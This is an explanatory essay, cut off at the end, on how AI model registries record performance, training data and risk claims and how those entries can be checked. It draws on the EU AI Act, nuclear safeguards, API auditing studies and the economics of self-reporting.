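# Checking what AI model registries record: performance, training data and risk assessments

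## What a model registry records and who writes the entries

An AI model registry is a central database of AI models, or of products built on them, that a government or an online platform runs for others to consult. Each entry gives the name, maker and purpose of a model or product, and sometimes its size, its test results or the harm it might do. Governments have long kept registries for other goods. The US Food and Drug Administration has them for drugs, medical devices and food facilities, and the European Chemicals Agency has one for substances that companies make in the EU, or import into it, in quantities above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the first significant AI registry to a 2019 New York City mayoral order, which covers the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. China announced a national registry in 2021.

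Engineers also use the term "model registry", but inside a software company it usually means a private store of trained models, which developers use to track versions and compare training runs, according to Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that surveyed AI regulation. The people who write the entries in such a store are largely the people who read them, so a wrong record mostly hurts them. Entries in a registry that outsiders consult are difficult to check mostly because the writers and readers are different people with different interests.

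Every entry has a writer, a keeper and a reader. The writer is nearly always the developer, the organisation that built the model. A developer's statement about its own model is a self-report if no outsider has checked it. The keeper is the body that stores the entry, such as the European Commission, a national ministry or a company with a website. It can know who wrote an entry but still know little about the model. The reader may be an official working out which rules apply, a hospital choosing a product or a programmer picking a model to build on. McKernon and colleagues hope that governments will also base new rules on the entries, such as stricter duties for models above some reported level of capability or computing power. Under such rules, an error in an entry could lead to the wrong legal duties being applied to a model.

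### What an entry describes

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. McKernon and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-3, one of its early models, on 499 billion tokens, and that the models in the GPT-3 family have between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. After training, the weights are stored as a file. Some developers publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or change it. Others keep it private and sell access to the model over the internet.

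Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It takes far less computation than the original training but can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. GPT-3 in its basic form only continued whatever text a user typed, and getting from there to the conversational ChatGPT took fine-tuning on human feedback.

Each new set of weights is a version, and developers often put many versions under one name. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and has since grown to at least fifty. A statement true of one version can therefore be false of another with the same name.

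A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tester gives the model every task, marks the answers and reports the share that are correct. Developers commonly publish these scores in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes what it is, its intended uses and its limitations.

Suppose a developer releases a language model, Model M, and writes three statements about it for a registry: M "scores 73% on a 500-question benchmark" (365 correct answers), "was trained only on licensed and public data", and "poses low risk of aiding serious cyberattacks". These are ordinary kinds of statement. The first is a measurement, the second describes the model's history, and the third is a judgement about what other people might do with the model. Registries differ considerably in whether they have a place for such statements.

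### The EU database for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, provides for a public database of "high-risk" AI systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment, policing and migration. Under *Article 71*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission sets up and controls the database, and the companies responsible for the systems enter the data. *Article 49*, in the same edition, requires a company to register a system before putting it on the market or into service. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register that use as well. Companies must also register a system they have judged not to be high-risk if it falls in an Annex III area.

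The public cannot see the entries for two groups of systems. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries are shorter and leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

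*Annex VIII*, again in the European Commission's edition, sets out the form, which has thirteen items for a high-risk system. Most identify the company and the product through names and contact details, trade name, intended purpose, market status and countries of sale. One is a "basic and concise description" of the data the system uses and how it operates. The company attaches its instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, which is its own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. The form has no item for benchmark scores, the sources of training data or the company's risk assessment. Performance figures can still appear in an attachment such as the instructions for use. Something close to a risk assessment appears only in the entries of public authorities, which must summarise their findings on how their use of a system affects fundamental rights and, where it applies,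 data protection.

Model M would not have its own entry in this database. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. If a recruitment firm built a tool on M to rank job applicants, the firm would register the tool. It might list M among the tool's components, but the entry would have no field for M's score, training data or usefulness to hackers.

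The company that writes an EU entry may also know less about the system than the developer does, because it may not have built it. EU law assigns the entry to a "provider", a term that includes a company that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name. The *Annex VIII* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints this definition alongside the text of the form.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for companies, on a trial version of the database's website, describes a short procedure for registering a system. The company proves its identity, with documents that vary by country, and then fills in an online form. For most systems, it supplies its own declaration and instructions. The Commission also mentions a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products, but only for biometric systems. The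 procedure described includes no step in which the Commission compares the contents of the form with the system.

The database does not seem to be open yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news outlet Euractiv on 28 July that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October. But Henning notes that the amendments did not move the separate article on registration, so companies may have had a duty since 2 August 2026 to register in a database that they cannot yet use. The European Commission's trial site, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, has the words "official database" on its front page, but they appear under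 the heading "POC", presumably for proof of concept, so the site is weak evidence of a working register.

### Open hubs

The largest registries by far are websites where developers share models. Hugging Face, the best known, held 2.9 million models and a million datasets in May 2026, according to Motger, Franch and Martínez-Fernández (2026), *A Framework for the Systematic Review of ML Assets in AI Registries*. No law created these sites. Whoever uploads a model normally writes its entry, and the main part of the entry is the model card.

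A card on such a hub starts with structured fields that software can read, such as the licence and the programming library the model needs. Free text follows, covering intended use and limitations, and often the datasets used to develop the model, its test scores and the older model from which the developer fine-tuned it. The platform adds its own information, such as download and "like" counts, and links to models derived from this one. The developer could put all three statements about Model M straight into the card in its own words.

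Whoever writes a registry entry can include or omit any claim. Motger and colleagues describe the information on hubs as sparse, inconsistent and different from one platform to the next, and note that missing fields make it much harder to judge whether a model suits a given purpose. They also warn that people re-upload models and their documentation to the same hub or another one, so researchers who want the original have to look for near-identical cards and compare dates. The account that posted a card may therefore belong to someone who had no part in training the model and could not answer a question about its data. Download counts are a poor substitute for checking, since they measure how many people downloaded the model and favour older models over newer ones.

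One advantage of hubs over government databases is that the card is often published with the model's weights, so a sceptical reader can download the model and test it.

### Filings that only officials read

A government can also collect information without publishing it, as the US tried to do for the most powerful models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models that could also be used for military or criminal purposes, developers had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no model had yet crossed the threshold. That month the Bureau of Industry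 and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed detailed rules that would require quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under such a scheme, if Model M had been large enough, its developer would have had to report any relevant red-team results on cyberattacks. The order had no similar requirement for ordinary benchmark scores or the licences on M's training data. Confidentiality makes it easier for a developer to be frank about weaknesses that an attacker or competitor could use. It also prevents the outside researchers most likely to notice a mistake from seeing the reports, which leaves the checking to whatever staff the agency has.

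### The 2024 proposal for national registries

McKernon and Glasser, with Deric Cheng and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, describe in some detail what a registry for frontier models, the most capable of their day, should contain. Each national government would run its own registry, and developers would have to register a qualifying model before giving the public access to it. As example thresholds, they suggest 10^26 training operations, 10^14 tokens of data or 10^12 active parameters, the parameters the model uses on a typical input. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They chose the numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024.

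Their list of fields is much longer on technical matters than the EU's:

- the developer's legal identity and contact details
- how open the model is, meaning whether users can get the weights, the training data or the source code
- size in parameters, with the total correct to within 10%
- computation used in training and any later fine-tuning, to within 10% of an independent assessment
- the amount of training data in tokens, to within 5%, and its type, such as text, images or genetic data
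- a high-level description of the model's architecture, that is, the design of its network
- general facts about the hardware, such as total computing capacity
- the security measures that protect the weights, data and code
- the methods and results of any evaluations or benchmarks that the developer has run
- what the model does and what it is for
- how the developer monitors the model after release

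The tolerances apply only to quantities. For architecture, McKernon and colleagues concede that officials would struggle to verify a description and that developers might keep theirs vague as a result. They are not entirely consistent about training data. In their summary they include where the data came from, but in the detailed recommendations they advise against requiring its source or copyright status at first. They argue that developers treat their data as a competitive asset and worry about lawsuits, so demanding details could provoke enough resistance to delay the whole registry. M's developer would give a token count and tick "text", but would not have to include the claim about licensed and public data.

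They take a similar middle course on evaluations. Developers would submit the nature and results of whatever tests they had run, but the registry would not require any test. The results would include, where possible, the result on each question, a summary of red-teaming and any risks found. McKernon and colleagues argue that the science was too young in 2024 for a compulsory test, and that an insensitive one could persuade the public that an unsafe model was safe. This seems reasonable, and question-by-question results would let an official see which questions a model got wrong as well as its overall score. But a developer that had never tested M for help with cyberattacks would have nothing to report and would still comply. Two developers could also report scores on different benchmarks, and the official could not compare their models.

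Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports in the American proposal too burdensome, and intervals of a year or more too long for a field that moves this fast. To save work, related versions could share an entry as a "family", with full details only for the most capable. A new version would need its own full submission if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, computation or data, or on a test of a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

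That rule does not suit fine-tuning well. Someone could fine-tune M until it no longer refused to help with attacks, while adding almost nothing to its size, data or computation. The capability test is supposed to catch such cases, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

Almost everything in the registry would be confidential. Approved officials could read the entries, and everyone else could search a public portal to see whether a developer had registered a given model. The case for secrecy is that the entries would contain trade secrets and possibly hints for misuse, and that developers would resist registration less. The portal matters because McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring business customers to use only registered models, and partly through fines. A customer who looked up M would learn that an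 entry existed but could not see the 73% in it, so checking that figure would be left to the developer and the agency.

Since September 2024, parts of this proposal have become law in some places. The US federal scheme that McKernon and colleagues modelled their advice about evaluations on lost its basis when the executive order was revoked. However, California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to file some risk information with the state, and China still runs the filing system it announced in 2021. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules and cut two items from the form for systems that companies consider not high-risk. The closest match to the proposed list of fields is in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires developers to document, among other things, a model's architecture and number of parameters.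 Developers keep this documentation and show it to the authorities on request, but it does not go into the public database.

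## What it means for an entry to be accurate

A registry entry can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true. An accurate entry is correct (its statements are true), complete (it includes everything the registry requires) and up to date, and it describes the model that people actually use. An entry can meet any three of these conditions and fail the fourth, as these versions of Model M's entry show.

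| Condition | How M's entry could fail only this one |
|---|---|
| Correct | M answered 315 of the 500 benchmark questions correctly (63%), but the entry gives 73%. |
| Complete | The registry requires every benchmark result. The developer ran two benchmarks and entered only one. |
| Up to date | "Low risk" was a fair judgement in January. In March someone published a way around M's refusals, and nobody revised the entry. |
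| About the model in use | The entry is true of the weights that the developer tested, but customers get a compressed version that scores 66%. |

Developers often replace their models, so an out-of-date entry is often also about the wrong model. But M's risk statement went out of date in March even though M's weights had not changed.

### Correctness and completeness in nuclear inspections

The pairing of correctness and completeness comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A state declares its material, and the agency tests the declaration. The IAEA (2013) describes verifying both correctness and completeness as its right and obligation. It must give credible assurance that the state has not diverted declared material to weapons and that the state has no undeclared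 nuclear activities.

Inspectors test correctness by visiting each declared site, measuring the material there and comparing it with the state's figures. Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, wrote in an IAEA (2003) article that this system had proved reliable for declared material. But until the early 1990s it had little capacity to find anything else, and inspectors tacitly assumed that a state's first report was complete. After a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, the agency's board approved a model "Additional Protocol" in 1997, under which states disclose much more, from uranium mines to exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

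Completeness is harder to establish because an omitted item leaves no entry for the inspector to check. The agency has to look for inconsistencies between the declaration and everything else it can find, such as operating records, import figures and satellite images. Finding none is evidence of completeness but not proof. The search also depends heavily on the state's goodwill, since it can require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. Hooper contrasts South Africa with North Korea. South Africa co-operated closely through a long and difficult review of its first report, and the review eventually succeeded. North Korea co-operated until problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether its first report was complete.

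The reforms have not closed the gap. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 92 others with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The number of states in the first group was still 75 in the next annual report, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026).

Model M presents the same difficulty. An official with access to M could test the 73% by running the 500 questions again, but would need the developer's internal test logs to learn whether it had run a second benchmark and left it out. Nuclear work tends to leave physical traces that environmental sampling can detect, but a deleted log may leave no trace. Lost training records are especially hard to replace. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that engineers can in principle regenerate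 the build log of ordinary software by building the software again, but cannot do this for a trained model because training involves randomness. The record made during training is therefore the only authoritative account.

Completeness also depends on what the registry requires. An EU entry for a tool built on M could be complete without any of the three statements about M. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues would require developers to report the results of any evaluations they had run, which leaves open whether one engineer's informal afternoon trial counts. Unless a registry decides such questions in advance, it will find it hard to show that an entry is incomplete.

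### Lies, mistakes, selective truths and vague claims

Suppose again that M answered 315 questions correctly and the entry gives 73%. The entry contains a lie if the developer knew the real figure, but an honest error if the scoring program marked 50 blank answers as correct. An outsider who repeats the test gets about 63% either way, and needs other evidence, such as the scoring program or internal messages, to tell a lie from an error. The distinction matters for deciding on a penalty, but either one misleads someone choosing a model by the same ten points.

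The other two statements can also be false either because the developer lied or because it was mistaken. It might have knowingly trained M on stolen private messages, or a data supplier might have given it a forged licence. The developer might have hidden an alarming result on cyberattacks, or misread it.

A true but selective statement is harder to catch than a false one. The entry may report that M answered 365 questions correctly but omit that this was the best of several attempts, a common problem with benchmark scores. It may state that all the data is licensed or public but omit that some licences allow only research use. Or it may base its "low risk" judgement on tests in which M refused most requests, and omit how much better M did at hacking once testers had removed the refusals. Whether the omission breaks a rule depends on whether the registry required the missing information.

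Some statements are too vague to be false. "Low risk of aiding serious cyberattacks" does not specify what "low" is relative to, which attacks are serious, or how skilled the attacker is. If a criminal used M to shut down a hospital, the developer could reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. "Public data" is also vague. It could mean works that are out of copyright, or anything a web browser can open, including pirated books. A checker can do less with such statements than with false ones, because no evidence could contradict them. A registry can avoid much of this problem by asking narrower questions. If a developer answers that "M completed 3 of 40 tasks in a named hacking test, with its refusals removed", someone else could repeat the test and find the answer wrong, although readers must still judge how worrying 3 out of 40 is.

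### Fixing the identity of a model

A checker also needs to know exactly which model an entry describes, and a name is not enough because many versions can share it. A file of weights can be identified by its cryptographic hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

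M's developer would compute the hash and put it in the entry. Anyone who downloaded M could compute the hash again and compare the two. Some storage systems also use the hash as the file's address. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that any change to the model's data in such a system produces a different address, so tampering is immediately apparent. The hash should also cover the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, because a model produces nonsense if its tokenizer does not match.

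A hash identifies a file but isn't evidence that the entry's claims about it are true. If the 73% is false, adding a hash only identifies the file that the false claim describes. A digital signature would add evidence of who made the claim. A hash mismatch also doesn't show how much the model has changed. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but may leave M's answers the same, while a few hours of fine-tuning also changes the hash and can remove M's refusals.

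The larger problem is that most people use a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The company running the service adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as web search. It may change any of these every week. If M's developer switched off the filter that blocks attack code, the "low risk" statement could become false while the hash of the weights stayed the same. If the developer gave M a search tool, M might look up the benchmark answers and score far above 73%.

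*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) considers registries as a way to track AI systems, but concludes that it is unclear what information they should store or how anyone could verify it. The paper also leaves open how large an update has to be before a registry should record it, and how to verify that the version an auditor examined is the one in use. Even with a good method for verifying this, developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them.

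Proposals since then have made more progress on what to store than on how to verify it. McKernon and colleagues would handle updates with their 20% rule and twice-yearly confirmations, which would miss most weekly changes. *AgentHub* (2025) describes a prototype registry for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with tools. Each version of an agent has a manifest, a structured description that the registry stores under its hash and never alters. Changeable information, such as whether the version is still current and what evidence exists about it, goes in a separate record. A user can recompute the manifest's hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. This design seems sensible, and a registry could use it for a service like M's, with a new manifest for each change of prompt or filter. But a user cannot tell from the hash whether the company is running what the manifest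 describes.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had just released, ranked second on LMArena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena is a public leaderboard that shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and calculates ratings from their votes. Willison later added a correction because the ranked model was a different version from the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had credited the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", a qualification that Willison had missed.

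On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its policies. In the published data, that version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A Meta spokesperson quoted by AiNews described it as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena".

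LMArena ranked the released version of Llama 4 Maverick below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A social media post of 11 April, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place. It did better on the index that the research group Epoch AI calculates, ranking 15th of 101 when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page.

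Meta's sentence about the rating was true and current when published. But a programmer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked. If the leaderboard had listed a hash of the ranked model, anyone with the released file could have noticed the mismatch, provided Meta had reported the hash honestly.

### Testing a service from outside

Customers who cannot get the file can still compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to run. Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Llama through an API, which lets a customer's software send in text and get text back. Running a model is expensive, so a company may save money by quantising it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. The company may also fine-tune the model or replace it with a smaller one. Customers cannot see these changes directly because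 they receive only text.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a standard statistical question of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They run the published weights on their own computers, collect answers to a set of prompts, and send the same prompts to the API. Models usually choose words partly at random, so even two identical copies will give different answers. The test checks whether the API's answers differ from the reference answers by more than the reference answers differ from each other.

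For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two have the same token. If S is the average count, the test statistic is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API)

Suppose two reference answers match in 20 positions on average. If the API runs the same model, its answers will also match each other, and the reference answers, in about 20 positions, so D will be near 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If the API's answers match each other in 26 positions on average but match the reference answers in only 18, D is 20 + 26 − 36 = 10. To check whether chance could explain the D they observed, the researchers draw both samples from the reference model many times and count how often D is at least that large.

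They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, with 25 fragments of Wikipedia text as prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full 32-bit weights.

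In the summer of 2024, they then examined 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with either the 16-bit or the full-precision weights. Eleven failed. No audit cost more than a dollar. On one model, Perplexity's answers were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that could change the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

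A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not necessarily that they are worse. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between D and the difference in accuracy.

Later researchers have considered providers that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several detection methods against providers that quantise the model, substitute another one at random or evade benchmarks, and suggests secure hardware as a possible solution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose queries are hard for a provider to recognise. It ranks the API's answer among answers from a genuine local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

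Honest providers also choose different settings for randomness, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested adapted versions of the two earlier methods, calibrated to tolerate this whole range of settings. With 200 requests, neither had any power to detect a provider that swapped the model on 10% of them. Some of the 11 failures of 2024 may have come from unusual but legitimate settings, which makes them harder to interpret.

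The company's own method scores how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, as an honest provider's settings would, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But in one trial, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This gap is worrying for a registry because a provider could easily serve an old version under a current name by mistake.

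All of these comparisons require the claimed model's genuine weights. If M's developer keeps them private, outsiders can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That could reveal a change, but not whether the service ever matched the entry.

### Studies of documentation

Most measurements of model documentation check whether developers have filled in the fields, not whether the contents are true. *Model Lakes* (2024), a paper on managing large collections of models, calls verifying model cards a "critical gap", separate from research on making them more complete.

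On Hugging Face, developers describe the technical side of their models more often than the risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information, which makes it laborious to check whether a card is missing something.

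*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Some indicators also cover parts of the identity problem, such as whether a company publishes a change log and whether it discloses the quantisation of the model it serves.

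The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because, as Stanford University (2025) notes, this was the first edition with new criteria. But some of the fall was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data. As worded, the indicator would give M's developer the point even for a wrong number. The same is true of newer scores, such as those in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. *MÖVE* rated 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, and the highest was 38, for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind.

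Even as measures of disclosure, these scores depend greatly on the questions asked. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100 in the Stanford-led index. Mamirov's team had language models judge public documents and gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. In the Stanford-led index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and another 36 concern its use after release.

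## Why a false entry can survive: incentives, penalties and the chance of being checked

Developers get credit on a transparency index for answering a question even if the answer is wrong. This would matter little if they nearly always answered truthfully, and there is a serious argument, with four premises, that they have good reason to.

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else. M's developer has the training logs, the data contracts and every test result, and an outsider would have to spend a lot of money to reconstruct even part of this.
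2. The law punishes false statements, sometimes heavily. McKernon and colleagues give the examples of Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion after promoting drugs for uses outside their registration, and Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion after installing software that cheated emissions tests.
3. Other people expose falsehoods. Rivals have a commercial reason to test each other's models, users try them every day, and a developer's own staff know what happened.
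4. Developers depend on their reputations. A hospital that finds one false figure in an entry will doubt all the others, and a company that hopes to sell to hospitals for years could lose far more than it gained from ten extra points on a benchmark.

If all this is right, a developer that lies in a registry takes a large risk for a small gain, and false entries should be rare and short-lived. Routine outside checks might then cost more than the errors they caught. This argument assumes only that developers act in their own interest. Most tax systems start from self-reports for similar reasons, although tax authorities also employ auditors.

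### When silence gives a developer away

Developers know most about their models, but they can only report what they have found out, and some may prefer not to find out. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this problem among employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly independent audit of how it treats applicants of different races and sexes, and to publish the results. Measuring bias may create evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, so employers have a financial reason not to do it. M's developer could have a similar reason not to check the copyright status of its training data.

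Economists have also studied when a seller that knows the truth will reveal it. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions it will do so without being forced. Suppose five developers have models that score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot publish a false one. Buyers know the five scores but not which model has which.

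- If every developer stays silent, buyers treat each model as average, at 70%.
- The developers with 80% and 90% do better by publishing, so they publish.
- The silent models now average 60%, so the developer with 70% publishes too.
- That leaves 50% and 60%, with an average of 55%, so the developer with 60% publishes.
- Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can work out its score.

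Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that publishing is cheap, buyers notice an omission, they know the developer has a score to publish, and nobody can publish a false score. The last condition is fairly close to being met when readers can download M and repeat the test.

AI registries often fail the condition that buyers know a score exists. If many developers never ran the test, a buyer who sees no score for M cannot tell whether its developer is hiding a bad one or has none, so a developer can withhold a poor score without being detected.

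New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much this ambiguity can matter. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because it covers only software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, which the city defines partly by how much weight the employer gives to the software's output. Two employers could use the same product and only one of them would need an audit. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might have decided that the law did not apply, might have put the report somewhere hard to find, or might have seen the results and decided to keep them private. Job applicants therefore cannot treat a missing audit as a bad sign, so employers lose little by not publishing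 one.

A registry could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring developers to write "not tested" where they ran no test. An empty field would then break the rules, and a developer that wanted to hide a result would have to lie.

### When talk is cheap

Unravelling also requires that readers can trust whatever a developer publishes. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies the opposite case, in which the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

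Suppose an official rates M's safety from 0 to 100 and considers every value equally likely before reading the entry. The developer knows the true value and wants the official's estimate to be 10 points too high. The official then cannot rely on an exact number in the entry. If the official believed it, a developer with a true value of 60 would write 70. The official would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then write 80.

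Only vaguer statements can convey anything. In this example the most informative arrangement has two categories, below 30 and above 30. The official's best guess is 15 for a model in the lower category and 65 for one in the upper. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants the official to estimate 40, which is 25 points from both guesses, so it is indifferent between the categories. A developer whose model is at 20 wants an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully picks the lower category. However, the official can't distinguish a model at 35 from one at 95, because both are in the upper category.

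The more the developer wants to exaggerate, the less it can communicate. In this example, once it wants an estimate 25 or more points too high, the official learns nothing from what it writes. A developer that only wants the highest possible rating will write "low risk" whatever the truth is.

In this theory the official is not fooled, because a sensible reader ignores a statement that every developer would make. Some of the harm falls on developers of safe models, who cannot distinguish themselves from the rest. Real readers are probably more trusting than the theory assumes, and some will be misled.

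If M's weights are public, others can check the 73% figure, and the optimistic theory roughly applies. "Trained only on licensed and public data" is much closer to cheap talk, since few readers could see the data. "Poses low risk" is closer still, because it is too vague for evidence to contradict. But if a false entry can bring a fine, none of the three statements about M is entirely cheap talk.

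### What a fine is worth

Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* treated breaking the law as a gamble. On this view, a false entry pays when

gain > audit rate × detection rate × fine

The audit rate is the chance that the agency examines an entry. The detection rate is the chance that an audit of a false entry reveals the falsehood. Suppose the agency audits 5% of entries and detects half of the false entries it audits, and the fine is €10 million. The expected penalty for a false entry is 0.05 × 0.5 × €10 million = €250,000. If claiming 73% instead of 63% would bring M's developer €1 million in extra profit, the developer would gain €750,000 on average by lying.

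To remove that advantage, the agency could raise the fine to €40 million or audit 20% of entries. Raising the fine costs the government almost nothing, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and a court may be reluctant to impose €40 million for a ten-point error. More thorough audits would also help. Auditors who only confirm that every field has an answer will catch almost no false entries, so even a large fine will have little effect.

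This calculation assumes that only the agency can discover the lie. Suppose there is also an independent 10% chance that an employee or a rival exposes it and the agency then imposes the same fine. The total chance of a fine rises from 2.5% to 12.25%, since 1 − (0.975 × 0.9) = 0.1225, and the expected penalty rises to €1.225 million, which is more than the developer gains by lying. Reputation can have a similar effect. A developer that would lose €30 million in business as well as the €10 million fine faces an expected loss of €1 million from audits alone. So the case for trusting self-reports rests much more on exposure and reputation than on fines, at least at these audit rates.

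Fines also do little to prevent honest mistakes. A developer that believes its 73% score is correct doesn't think it is risking a fine, although the threat of one might persuade it to check its scoring program.

An agency may also want to know how common false entries are, which takes less work than deterring them. If 5% of entries are false, a check of one random entry has a 95% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 59 random checks find at least one false entry is

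1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If 59 checks find nothing wrong, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are false. This assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If checks detect only half of them, the agency needs 119 clean checks for the same confidence. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are false, it needs 299, even if checks detect every false entry.

In a registry of 2,000 entries with 100 false ones, the 59 checks would find about three false entries and leave about 97. They would cover only 3% of the entries, so they would do little to deter someone from lying. The calculation also works only if the agency picks entries at random. Officials who examine the most suspicious entries will catch more falsehoods per check, but they cannot use the results to estimate the rate of false entries in the whole registry.

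### Fines for a false entry in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its main fines in Article 99 of Chapter XII. Two of the article's paragraphs could apply to false information, but the more explicit one does not cover the public database.

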